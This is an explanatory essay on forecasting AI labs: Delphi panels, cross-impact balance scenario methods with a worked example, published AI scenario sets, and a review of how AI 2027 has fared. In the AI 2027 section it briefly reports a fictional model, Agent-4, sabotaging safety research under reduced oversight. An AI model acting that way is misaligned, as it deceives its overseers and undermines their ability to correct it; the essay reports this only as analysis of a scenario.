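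Participants in the workshop on government projects estimated the probability of several kinds of state control, while the Council's respondents considered the consequences of nationalisation. No panel in these exercises was asked both how likely state control was and how it would affect rival labs. Multiplying the workshop's probabilities by the Council's percentages would be a mistake, because those percentages show how many respondents gave an answer, not how much more concentrated the industry would become.

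### What experts expect and what they want

A Policy Delphi is a version of the Delphi method that maps disagreements about policy rather than seeking consensus. Participants judge separately how likely a development is and how desirable it would be, because people who want or fear strict rules may overestimate their likelihood.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Delphi study to question 29 European experts in mid-2024. They believe it was the first Delphi study on the governance of AI itself. Most Delphi work on AI concerns its use in a particular sector, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing. Citing Alon, Haidar and colleagues' 2025 review of recent Delphi studies, they note that very few, if any, had examined specific governance mechanisms.

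In the first round, 22 experts rated statements on two five-point scales. The table gives the percentage who chose one of the top two points on each scale.

| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments over the next ten years | 81 | 0 |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on ever larger models in the next few years | about 13 | 48 |
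| Treaties or international bodies will provide robust global governance by the end of the decade | 28 | 86 |
| The EU's approach will hinder innovation and drive companies and skilled workers elsewhere | 19 | 5 |

The right-hand column shows what Europe's experts wanted. Most wanted strong international institutions but expected governments to fall behind instead. Support for restrictions on large models was much weaker, at almost half, and few experts thought such restrictions likely. One respondent observed that the EU, which regulates more willingly than most, had settled for very basic safeguards on the largest open-source models. Another considered concentrated power a more important problem than safety.

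In the second round, 84 per cent of those who answered considered sufficient resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities important if the AI Act was to keep up with technology. But in the first round the panel had reached no strong consensus on whether the AI Office would become a powerful enforcer. That question matters more to a lab, because a demanding law with a weak enforcer may change its published policies without much changing its conduct. In the second round, 80 per cent also opposed relying on the industry to regulate itself. Like the answer about resources, this is a preference and doesn't predict whether governments will go on relying on self-regulation.

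Industry supplied only two of the 22 responses in the first round and one of the 19 in the second. The rest came from academics, officials and think tanks. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have produced greater faith in formal regulation. It may also have affected what the panel expected to happen. Only 19 per cent thought that EU rules would drive companies away, and people who write or study those rules have reasons to hope they won't. A panel with ten lab executives might have given a very different figure, though the executives would also have had an interest in the answer.

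The study also departs from ordinary Delphi practice. The researchers did not return the full first-round results to the panel or ask it to revise its answers, and only 12 people took part in both rounds. They did this to hear more points of view and to move on to concrete policies. As a result, the study was closer to two linked surveys, and it provides no evidence about whether feedback improves forecasts.

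The statements are also hard to score. Ojanen and colleagues say that the lack of concrete restrictions on large models has since confirmed their panel's view. That was a reasonable claim in 2025, but "severely restricted" and "the next few years" are vague, and those who disagree can now cite the American order of June 2026. The panel's scepticism in 2024 is compatible with the even odds that LEAP's panelists gave two years later, because LEAP's question only requires one government to block one release by 2030, whereas the European statement describes severe restrictions on developing and deploying ever larger models generally.

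Forecasting panels could easily add a separate question about desirability. At the workshop on government projects, for example, the organisers could have asked each participant whether they would welcome such a project. If the policy experts who gave high probabilities also wanted the government to take charge, the gap between their 40 per cent and the forecasters' 28 would look more like a result of preference. Their estimate would deserve more attention if they dreaded such a project.

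## Building a set of scenarios from drivers

Panels mostly forecast one event at a time, such as a government taking charge of an AI project or ordering a lab to hold back a model. But a lab that loses its security team in the month a strict law takes effect is in a different position from one that faces either problem alone, and separate probabilities don't describe that position. Scenario builders combine events first, then ask what each combination would mean for someone who has to act.

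### From a decision to a few drivers

Scenario builders start by choosing the decision the scenarios will inform and the date they will describe. Suppose the software firm that depends on one lab's model must decide in early 2027 whether to give that lab all its business for three years. The firm's scenarios should describe the lab and its surroundings at the end of 2029, when the contract is about to expire. They should include a factor only if it could affect whether the contract turns out to be a good deal.

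*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the foresight team at Britain's Government Office for Science, has a fixed date but is not built around a single decision. It is meant for every government department, so its scenarios are deliberately broad, and each policy team has to work out what they would mean for its own field.

The next step is to list the drivers, the forces that could change the outcome. A Delphi panel's opening round is a good way to collect them. For the firm they might include competition, regulation, departures of senior staff, the pace of releases, chip supply and public opinion. Panelists then score every driver from 1 to 5 for importance and for uncertainty. If chip supply gets 5 for importance but 2 for uncertainty, because the lab has already signed its supply contracts, it stays the same in every scenario. If public opinion gets 2 for importance, the firm can leave it out.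 Drivers that score high on both are the critical uncertainties, and the scenarios should differ in these.

Whether a driver is uncertain depends on who will use the scenarios. A customer doesn't know how fast a lab will release models, but the lab's board decides it. If the board builds a release pace into its scenarios, it can't use them to test that decision. The Government Office for Science leaves any intervention by the UK government out of its scenarios so that officials can test their policies against them.

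Each critical uncertainty then needs two or more possible states, with definitions as exact as those in a forecasting question. "Regulation is binding" could mean that a law in the lab's home country imposes fines for releasing a model that has failed a required test. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses definitions of this kind. For example, a developer counts as a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

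### Grid, morphological analysis and cross-impact balance

The quickest way to combine drivers is a two-axis grid. The builders pick the two most critical uncertainties, use them as the axes, and write a scenario for each quarter of the grid. With competition and regulation as the axes, the firm could have four scenarios in an afternoon. The writer then has to add staff departures and releases to each scenario as the story seems to require. If senior staff leave in one of them, a reader can't tell whether somebody thought that through or just needed a setback for the plot.

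Morphological analysis, which the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed, keeps all the drivers. The builders compare each state of each driver with each state of the others and strike out pairs that can't both be true. Four drivers with two states each give 16 combinations and 24 pairs to check. Each pair occurs in four combinations, so if the panel decides that eased competition and fast model releases can't occur together, it rules out four of the 16. But two states can be compatible and still unlikely to last together. Checking pairs also misses any contradiction that arises only from a combination of three drivers.

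Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, is a method for judging how long a combination of driver states would last. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts use published research, expert consultation or estimates based on experience to judge how strongly each state of a driver promotes or inhibits each state of the others. They then look for combinations in which every driver is in the state that the others favour most.

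| Method | Judgements needed for four drivers with two states each | Result | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-axis grid | The choice of two drivers | Four futures | How the other drivers would behave |
| Morphological analysis | 24 pair checks | Every combination without a contradictory pair | Which combinations would last |
| Cross-impact balance | 48 scores | Combinations that sustain themselves | How sure the experts were of each score, unless they record it |

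The work grows quickly with the number of drivers. Fifteen drivers with three states each need 945 pair checks for morphological analysis and 1,890 scores for cross-impact balance. At two minutes a score, the cross-impact scoring would take a panel 63 hours. Broll and Blumberg, in *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, reduce the workload by narrowing many possible factors to a few external drivers. They produce four consistent energy scenarios to 2050.

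### A cross-impact balance for one lab

The example below is illustrative, and its scores don't come from a panel or study. It uses four drivers relevant to the firm's contract: competition (intense or eased), regulation (voluntary or binding), senior staff (stable or leaving) and releases (fast or cautious).

Scores run from −3, for a state that strongly hinders another, to +3, for one that strongly promotes it. Since each driver has only two states, the example assumes that whatever promotes one hinders the other equally. A −2 under "releases fast" therefore also means +2 for cautious releases, and the table needs 24 numbers instead of 48.

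| Influence of | on competition intense | on regulation voluntary | on staff stable | on releases fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition intense | | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| Competition eased | | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Regulation voluntary | +1 | | 0 | +1 |
| Regulation binding | −1 | | +1 | −2 |
| Staff stable | 0 | 0 | | −1 |
| Staff leaving | +1 | −1 | | +1 |
| Releases fast | +2 | −1 | −2 | |
| Releases cautious | −1 | +1 | +2 | |

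Each score needs a reason. For example, intense competition gets +3 for fast releases because a lab that waits loses customers. It also gets +3 for voluntary regulation, on the assumption that a government won't slow down its own labs during a race. Senior staff who leave may join or found competitors, which adds to competition, and they may warn legislators, which counts against voluntary regulation.

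To test a combination, the analyst takes one driver at a time and adds up the scores it receives from the other three. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, write the sum for state l of driver j as

θ(j, l) = Σ C(i → j),

where the sum runs over all the other drivers i, and C is the score that driver i, in its present state, gives to state l. A combination is consistent if no driver has another state with a higher sum than its present one. Ties are allowed.

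A race between labs passes this test. Suppose that competition is intense, regulation voluntary, senior staff leaving and releases fast.

| Driver | Scores from the other three | Sum | State favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | +1, +1, +2 | +4 | Intense |
| Regulation | +3, −1, −1 | +1 | Voluntary |
| Senior staff | −1, 0, −2 | −3 | Leaving |
| Releases | +3, +1, +1 | +5 | Fast |

A positive sum favours the state named in the column heading of the first table, and a negative sum favours the other state. Each of the four drivers is in the state that the other three favour, so the combination is stable.

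Suppose the lab tries to stay careful during the race. Competition is intense and regulation voluntary, but staff are stable and releases cautious. Competition has a sum of 0, a tie, so it can stay intense. Regulation has +4 and staff +1, so they also stay as they are. But releases receive +3 from competition, +1 from voluntary regulation and −1 from stable staff. The total of +3 favours fast releases, so the combination doesn't sustain itself. If the lab speeds up its releases, the sum for staff falls from +1 to −3 and they begin to leave, which results in the race described above.

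Only one other of the 16 combinations passes. In it, competition has eased, regulation is binding, staff are stable and releases are cautious, with sums of −2, −1, +4 and −5. Two of the four quadrants in a two-axis grid of competition and regulation would therefore contain no combination that lasts, at least on these scores.

Suppose a hastily released model then causes an accident, and the panel revises one score. It now thinks fast releases push governments much harder towards binding law, so it changes their score for voluntary regulation from −1 to −3. In the race, the sum for regulation drops from +1 to −1, and the race no longer sustains itself. A combination that failed before now does: intense competition, binding regulation, staff leaving and fast releases, with sums of +2, −1, −2 and +2. The lab keeps releasing fast despite the binding law because competition has a stronger effect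 on releases. Even if the panel strengthened the law's effect on releases from −2 to −3, the sum would still be +1 in favour of fast releases. The calm combination still sustains itself because the new score applies only when releases are fast.

The race depended on a one-point margin in regulation, so the panel should spend its time on the three scores behind that sum rather than on the releases, where the margin was five points. The firm also learns that a binding law may not give it the careful supplier it hoped for.

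A consistent combination isn't necessarily likely, and Ross and Ross warn that it may not even make a coherent story. The method also identifies stable states, but a lab might spend most of a three-year contract moving from one combination to another, and the firm would have to deal with that transition too.

### Choosing a few and writing them out

The builders then choose a few contrasting scenarios from the remaining combinations. The two that remain after the accident would make a good pair because they differ in three of the four drivers. The firm might also include the careful lab in a race, even though that combination failed the test, if its business plan implicitly assumes that future.

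The writers then have to explain how the world gets from today to the chosen combination. CFG drafted its scenarios year by year. Scenarios that begin the same way share the same text until the event that separates them. A short version for the firm might read as follows.

> In 2027 two rivals match the lab's best model within weeks, and the lab halves its testing time. A faulty release causes losses at several banks in 2028, and a law requiring outside tests takes effect the following January. The lab passes the tests and keeps to its schedule. Its head of security and two research leaders resign. In 2029 the firm has to adapt to eleven new versions of the model, two of which the lab withdraws within days.

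A reader who doubts part of this story can identify the score they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks the law would slow the lab down disagrees with the −2 for the effect of binding regulation on fast releases, or with the +3 for the effect of competition.

### Scenario sets built for AI

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It started with five critical uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team used morphological analysis and impact mapping to test each outcome against every other, and cut the list to 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This was a sensible way to use a large group, because the experts judged a short list of concrete futures, but voting favours combinations that many people already find interesting.

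The office rewrote the evidence and the scenarios for the 2026 edition. It made labour displacement a separate uncertainty to distinguish how widely people use AI from how many jobs it replaces. The six uncertainties are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Progress slows in two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off until AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The office added the Augmented Growth theme to balance risks with opportunities.

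Slow Burn and Open Frontier show why the extra axes are useful. Both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution and 4 for security, while Open Frontier scores 5 and 2. In Open Frontier, freely available models come close to the best proprietary ones, the leading labs lose value and malicious use spreads. In Slow Burn, a market fall in 2028 leads frontier developers to concentrate on infrastructure and on selling their existing models, and spending cuts hold back safety research. That last detail is useful to anyone forecasting a lab because it connects investors' mood to research inside the company.

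The office concedes that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, and that laws, habits or restricted access could prevent this. The assumption works like a cross-impact score. If the office had published a matrix of such scores, readers could change this one and see which scenarios still held.

CFG started with 25 parameters and kept nine. It dropped those it considered upstream, such as a public backlash, because they matter mainly through their effect on other parameters. It also dropped those it considered downstream, such as job losses, because they mostly follow from the rest. The remaining nine are yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the others into about ten stories, and revised these into five scenarios with alternative endings: Plateau, Big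 AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

Three of the four pruning rules that CFG gives as examples are questionable. One excludes an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can already greatly speed up its own research. But CFG's signs of an arms race include government investments of more than $10 billion, and a government might well invest that much in order to automate research first. Two other rules don't match CFG's own explanations or definitions. CFG says it left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, but the rule removes the combination of such models and inadequate safeguards, which is when misuse is most likely. CFG also defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but describes it in the rule as at least a year.

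Applied as written, the four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Most of the reduction to ten stories therefore came from the team's judgement about which futures were similar and which mattered for policy. CFG acknowledges that such judgements vary between people, and it published enough of its working for others to find these errors.

CFG's 20 outside experts came from universities, civil society and government. CFG excluded people with direct industry ties to keep the group free of commercial interests, although at least one member had worked at OpenAI. The experts commented on drafts, in writing and in discussions, but did not vote or estimate probabilities. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but it added a second ending after experts said that rivals might settle into a long standoff. It also consulted the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*,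 a single detailed scenario. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, and the British office ruled likelihoods out of scope.

The largest set of combinations comes from a US study, *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), which used 14 dimensions with three or four states each, giving 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers sent a survey to universities, AI companies with safety teams, research groups and online forums. Seventy-nine people rated how likely each state was, and 42 rated its impact on society and security, which many found harder to judge. The researchers acknowledge a strong Western bias.

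The likelihood ratings can't be probabilities. Respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI at 42 per cent within 20 years, 66 per cent in 20 to 40 years and 43 per cent after more than 40 years. These figures add up to 151 per cent, but advanced AI can first arrive in only one of these periods, so probabilities could add up to at most 100 per cent.

Kilian and colleagues next paired the states and averaged each pair's ratings. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 51 per cent and a competitive, moderately fast transition had 55 per cent, so the pair received 53 per cent. If these were probabilities, the chance of both occurring would be at most 51 per cent, and 28 per cent if they were independent. A clustering program then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups, putting pairs with similar likelihood and impact together, and the researchers assigned each state to the group in which it scored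 highest.

This process groups states that people rated similarly, without checking whether they could coexist. It produced four scenarios, called Balancing Act, Accelerating Change, Shadow Intelligent Networks and Emergence. In Accelerating Change, a few technology companies become powerful enough to displace the nation state, yet safety standards and governance are good despite tense politics. The researchers reasonably present such pairings as a source of unusual ideas, but nobody tested whether a company with that much power would comply with the standards. In Emergence, an arms race leads some major companies to work with the military or become state property. Both scenarios raise good questions about labs, but the millions of combinations don't make either scenario more credible, because the method never tested a full combination.

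### The missing lab

The drivers behind these scenario sets cover some of a lab's conditions much better than others. The table lists only the drivers that each set's builders chose, and their scenarios may touch on other conditions too.

| Condition | Government Office for Science | CFG | Kilian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and leadership | None | None | None |
| Culture and decision rules | None | Considered a lab crossing its own safety threshold without safeguards, then dropped it | Whether labs cooperate on safety |
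| Technology | Capability; security | Useful agents; automated research; safeguards; control of very capable systems | Capability; speed of change; type of AI; safety methods |
| Spending and capital | Limits on computing power, as part of capability | Considered an economic crisis, then dropped it | None |
| Laws and state involvement | Cooperation between countries | A treaty; American and Chinese state projects | International governance; whether a state or a company builds the system |
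| Competition | How many companies and countries reach the frontier | A clear front-runner; the American lead; open models | Cooperation, isolation, monopoly or arms race |

These builders wrote mainly for governments and security analysts, who have less need to know whether a particular research chief will stay. But CFG's decision to drop the safety threshold shows how a set of scenarios can leave out what happens inside a lab. CFG was unsure whether a company in that position would find a way to keep building larger models. It treated the threshold as upstream because its main effects would be on the other developers and on the chance of a treaty. That is reasonable for a government, but whether its supplier would stop is most of what the software firm needs to know.

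Leaving out an internal driver can also change the external conditions in a set of scenarios. In the illustrative matrix, the accident leads to binding law partly because departing staff warn legislators. Without the staff driver, the sum for regulation after the accident is +3 − 3 = 0, a tie, so voluntary rules could remain. A panel forecasting a lab could use a published set for the external conditions and add two or three drivers of its own, but it would have to check the new combinations for contradictions.

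### A panel inside one language model

The main obstacle to cross-impact balance is the time experts must spend on scoring. Ross and Ross tried to remove it in a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050 by having a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all the experts. These were five specialists, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They told the model to argue, avoid agreeing too quickly, and then record one agreed answer for each item. The simulated panel settled on 15 drivers with three states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations, and filled in the whole matrix.

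It also gave every score a confidence level from 1 to 5, which the researchers used to test how far the results depended on uncertain scores. In each of 10,000 runs, a program drew every score at random from a distribution around the agreed value. The standard deviation was 0.2 for the highest confidence and 1.5 for the lowest, and grew for later years. The program then adjusted the drivers in response to one another in five-year steps, with occasional random shocks.

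A human panel could borrow this part of the method. In the lab example before the accident, voluntary regulation held despite the race, but only by one point. If the panel were very sure of all three scores in that sum, random draws would almost never change the result to binding law. If the panel had the lowest confidence in them, the draws would change it in more than a third of the runs, and the firm would be unwise to rely on it.

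Ross and Ross say their procedure takes days instead of the months a conventional one needs. It also produced transcripts of more than 250,000 words, where readers can look up the argument for any score. Both are advantages over a workshop that leaves only a finished matrix. But the five specialists share one model's errors, as repeated runs of a model do, and requiring consensus brings back the weakness of the expert commission. The paper is a proof of concept that has not yet passed peer review, and its results don't show whether human specialists would have filled in the matrix the same way.

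Energy is also an easier subject than an AI lab for a language model, whose training data presumably includes much more about power grids and carbon prices than about how a particular lab's board responds to a warning from its security chief. The model could draft the matrix for a human panel, which could then focus on the scores that decide the result. The researchers designed their procedure to allow that kind of intervention.

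### Five stories for thousands of combinations

Six scales with five points each allow 15,625 combinations, and the British office wrote up five of them. One objection is that even a well-chosen set of scenarios will prepare readers for a few futures and leave them unprepared for the rest.

Many combinations differ only in ways that wouldn't change a decision, so the problem is smaller than it looks from the numbers. In the lab example, two of the 16 combinations were enough to describe every resting point. But that was true for only one set of scores, and a single revision replaced one of the two. The objection is strongest where experts disagree about how the drivers affect each other, as they usually do with AI labs.

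In exploratory modelling, analysts instead write a computer model of the situation, run it thousands of times with different assumptions, and look for plans that do tolerably well in most of the runs. They don't need to agree on which run is most likely. In Robust Decision Making, a version associated with RAND, analysts propose a plan, search the runs for the conditions under which it fails, and then try to fix it.

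Suppose the software firm tests its exclusive contract in 10,000 runs, and the contract leads to heavy losses in 1,800 of them. A search program looks for a simple description of these failures and finds that 2,500 runs combine binding regulation with departing staff, of which 1,500 are failures. The description therefore covers 83 per cent of all failures, and 60 per cent of the runs that fit it are failures. The firm could then ask for a right to leave the contract if a new law takes effect and a certain number of senior staff resign, and run the model again with that clause.

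The 1,800 failures are 18 per cent of the runs, but that share depends on how the analysts chose their assumptions, so it isn't the contract's chance of failing. If they had included twice as many runs with binding regulation, the share would probably have been higher, even though the actual risk to the contract would be the same.

Running a model thousands of times also can't show the effect of an influence that the model leaves out. Engineers can write believable equations for chip supply or the cost of computing power, but nobody has a tested equation for how a research team reacts when its employer drops a safety promise. If the modeller guesses that equation wrong, all 10,000 runs contain the mistake, and the number of runs may make the result look more solid than a story written by one person. There seems to be no published model of this kind for an individual AI lab. Ross and Ross's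 simulations use a fairly similar technique, but they deal with energy and explore pathways without testing a plan against them.

A modest version would be practical for a lab. A panel could fill in a small matrix, vary the scores it doubts, and record which combinations keep appearing and which of them would hurt the firm. The writers would then turn three or four of these combinations into stories. They could explain why they chose them, and a sceptic could rerun the calculation with other scores.

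## The single detailed scenario, and how AI 2027 has fared

A writer can also develop one scenario in detail instead of several contrasting ones like the Government Office for Science's five. The writer starts from today, describes what is most likely to happen in the next few months as if it had happened, and then asks what would follow from it.

Suppose a new law requires a lab to submit its models for outside tests. The writer thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the lab will comply and a 45 per cent chance that it will sue, so the lab complies in the story. If the most likely next event then has a 60 per cent chance, the story's probability after two steps is 33 per cent, and the futures that the writer left out have a combined probability of 67 per cent.

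Choosing the most likely step each time doesn't guarantee the most likely story. Suppose compliance has a 55 per cent chance and could lead to three equally likely outcomes, while a lawsuit has a 45 per cent chance and would end in a settlement 90 per cent of the time. Each compliance story then has a probability of about 18 per cent, while the story in which a lawsuit ends in a settlement has a probability of about 40 per cent. A writer who looks only one step ahead will miss this, which is a good reason to write the whole story more than once.

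### Writing AI 2027

The best-known detailed scenario about AI labs is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier.

Kokotajlo had tried the method before in "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 scenario describing the years up to 2026. His colleagues credit him with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, that models would reason step by step in text and do better when given more computing time per answer, that the United States would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, and that a training run would cost $100 million. They concede that he also got many things wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that a reader who overlooked the date might take the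 piece for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". This is impressive for one person's guesses, but both assessments come from people who worked with him, and scenarios from 2021 that failed have attracted much less attention. The successes they list concern technology, spending and chips, not who runs a lab or how it makes decisions.

For *AI 2027*, the team wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and did it again. The first ending, in which the leading lab keeps racing, followed from what they thought most plausible. For the second, a "slowdown", they went back to the point where the endings branch and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They found this harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a bad position. Only the first ending therefore comes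 purely from the step-by-step method. The team recommends neither ending as a plan.

More than 100 people commented on drafts, and the team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played the labs and governments. The reviewers thanked on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page include Yoshua Bengio, who recommends the scenario, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about language models, so being thanked there doesn't imply agreement with the scenario. The team offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

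Separate quantitative forecasts support the story's dates. One estimates when an AI system will match the best human programmer at a lab, based partly on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that models can complete. Another estimates how quickly AI will advance after that. For each advance, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. An advance that would take humans three years takes less than four months if AI makes the research ten times as fast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates for both questions and for revenue.

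These models have changed since publication, though the dates in the story have stayed the same. In July 2025 the team made corrections that pushed back its median date for the programmer by a year and a half, and in December it replaced a mistaken graph. The blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline models.

Even in April 2025, AI 2027 depicted faster progress than its writers' central expectations. They called 2027 the single most likely year (the mode) for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. For example, if the chances are 5 per cent for 2026, 20 for 2027, 15 for 2028 and 12 for 2029, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of the writers put the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a one in five chance of progress at least that fast.

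### The lab in the story

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever lab is leading. Its main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. The table sorts the main claims by whether they concern conditions inside or outside the lab.

| | Condition | What happens in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Research speed | OpenBrain's own systems make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 4 times by March 2027, 10 times by June and 50 times by September |
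| Internal | Staff | Researchers become managers of AI teams in January 2027; by June most can't usefully contribute |
| Internal | Spending | Computing costs $40 billion in 2026, against revenue of $35 billion |
| Internal | Security | By mid-2026 OpenBrain can resist top criminal groups but not a determined state, and China steals a model in February 2027 |
| Internal | Safety team | It tests models and warns the leadership, but can't stop a model on its own authority |
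| Internal | Decisions | Company leaders decide until October 2027, when government officials join them on an Oversight Committee |
| External | US government | It is a growing customer in late 2026, helps to run security from February 2027 and joins the management in October |
| External | American rivals | They are three to nine months behind; in July 2027 they call for rules to slow OpenBrain, too late |
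| External | Chinese rival | DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027 |
| External | Public opinion | In July 2027, 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove |

A research speed of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The team attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. When algorithmic progress is 10 times as fast, total progress is therefore about (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5, times as fast, which the team gives as about 5.

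In the scenario, adding AI workers also speeds up research less than proportionally. In March 2027, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. But the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because extra programming brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research become bottlenecks.

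Some of AI 2027's most useful claims for forecasting a real lab are about how external conditions change internal ones. After the theft, the government wants tighter security, and by May OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires clearances for everyone who works on its models. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathisers, the last because they might become whistleblowers. Security measures meant to stop spies therefore also remove people who might have objected to a dangerous model.

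In September the safety team finds signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research, and asks the leadership to stop using it. The leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest. The two endings begin with the choice between stopping Agent-4 and continuing to use it with more monitoring.

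The team warns that its scenario is much less certain after 2026. Through 2026, the team mostly extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the effects of AI on AI research begin to compound, and the team thinks that year's progress could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

### How the authors arrived at 65 per cent

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for the previous year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025 and at $500 billion in October, but the scenario had the leading companies reaching $500 billion by June. By a simple count of months, reality took six where the scenario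 allowed two, a pace of about a third. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

The group sorted 15 such predictions into categories and combined the categories' results. This gave 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace, depending on the calculation, which the group summarised as roughly 65 per cent. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

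The difference arises because seven of the 15 concern computing power, and most of those grew about as predicted. Suppose, for illustration, that those seven average 0.95 and the other eight average 0.575. The mean of all 15 is 0.75. But if computing power is one of five equally weighted categories and the other four average 0.575, the mean is 0.65. The group prefers categories because its forecast depends less on the amount of computing power than on what the resulting systems can do. That is reasonable, but anyone who repeats the exercise should choose the weights in advance, since they can change the result by ten points.

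The group then used the 65 per cent figure to adjust its dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. The group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so its adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030. Its preliminary figure for July 2026 was 75 per cent of the predicted pace, which would move the dates earlier again.

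The grades for individual measures depend on some debatable choices. For example, the length of coding tasks that models complete with 80 per cent reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published by mistake. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for the prediction because readers saw that curve, though the 1.04 figure is the better test of the model.

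The speed-up from AI in a lab's own research raises a similar problem. It is the most important number about a lab's internal technology, but also one of the least certain in the grading. When the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this category scored only 17 per cent, an *AI 2027* author replied that the low score came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting level. *AI 2027* was published before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Its authors later decided that the speed-up in early 2025 had been smaller than they had assumed, and that by the end of the year it had only reached about the level they had first estimated for the beginning. If there are five equal categories, raising this score from 17 to 100 would add about 17 points to the average.

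Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected 88 per cent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. Their forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue was also only about half the actual figure. But the AI Futures Project helped to write that analysis, and the survey partly tracks the view of AI behind *AI 2027*, so this comparison is not very independent.

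The scenario's authors have done most of the work of comparing *AI 2027* with events, and outside gradings so far are informal. One reader said that, if pressed, he would have put its accuracy at 75 to 80 per cent. Another posted a ChatGPT estimate of 70 per cent for March 2026, which ChatGPT had reached by adjusting the authors' own figure of 65 per cent. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits the scenario with predicting that coding agents would quickly take over in early 2026, and something like the dispute over Anthropic's Fable model, but he is a co-author of the scenario and so not a neutral judge. Sarma and colleagues would like outsiders to test influential AI forecasts as thoroughly as researchers test climate models, by attacking their core assumptions and comparing predictions with outcomes.

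### Which claims about labs have a grade

Of its claims about labs, *AI 2027* was most clearly wrong about competition. It put the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but by early 2026 the group thought the real lead among American companies was zero to two months. One reader objected that no company is clearly in the lead, because each is ahead in different areas. The error affects later parts of the story, because OpenBrain can keep its best model for its own research partly because its American rivals have nothing as good to sell. A lab with a lead of a few weeks would lose customers if it did the same. A small lead doesn't rule this out, however, since Anthropic later held back its Mythos model despite close competition.

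The group also reviewed the text for 2025 passage by passage and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some were easy, such as the prediction that OpenBrain would have a document setting out how its models should behave. The group admits that real labs already had such documents when the scenario was published. The scenario also describes OpenBrain's decision to concentrate on systems that speed up AI research. The group replied that AI was helping a great deal with coding and less with other research. That answer assesses what the systems could do, but it doesn't settle whether any lab had made the same strategic choice.

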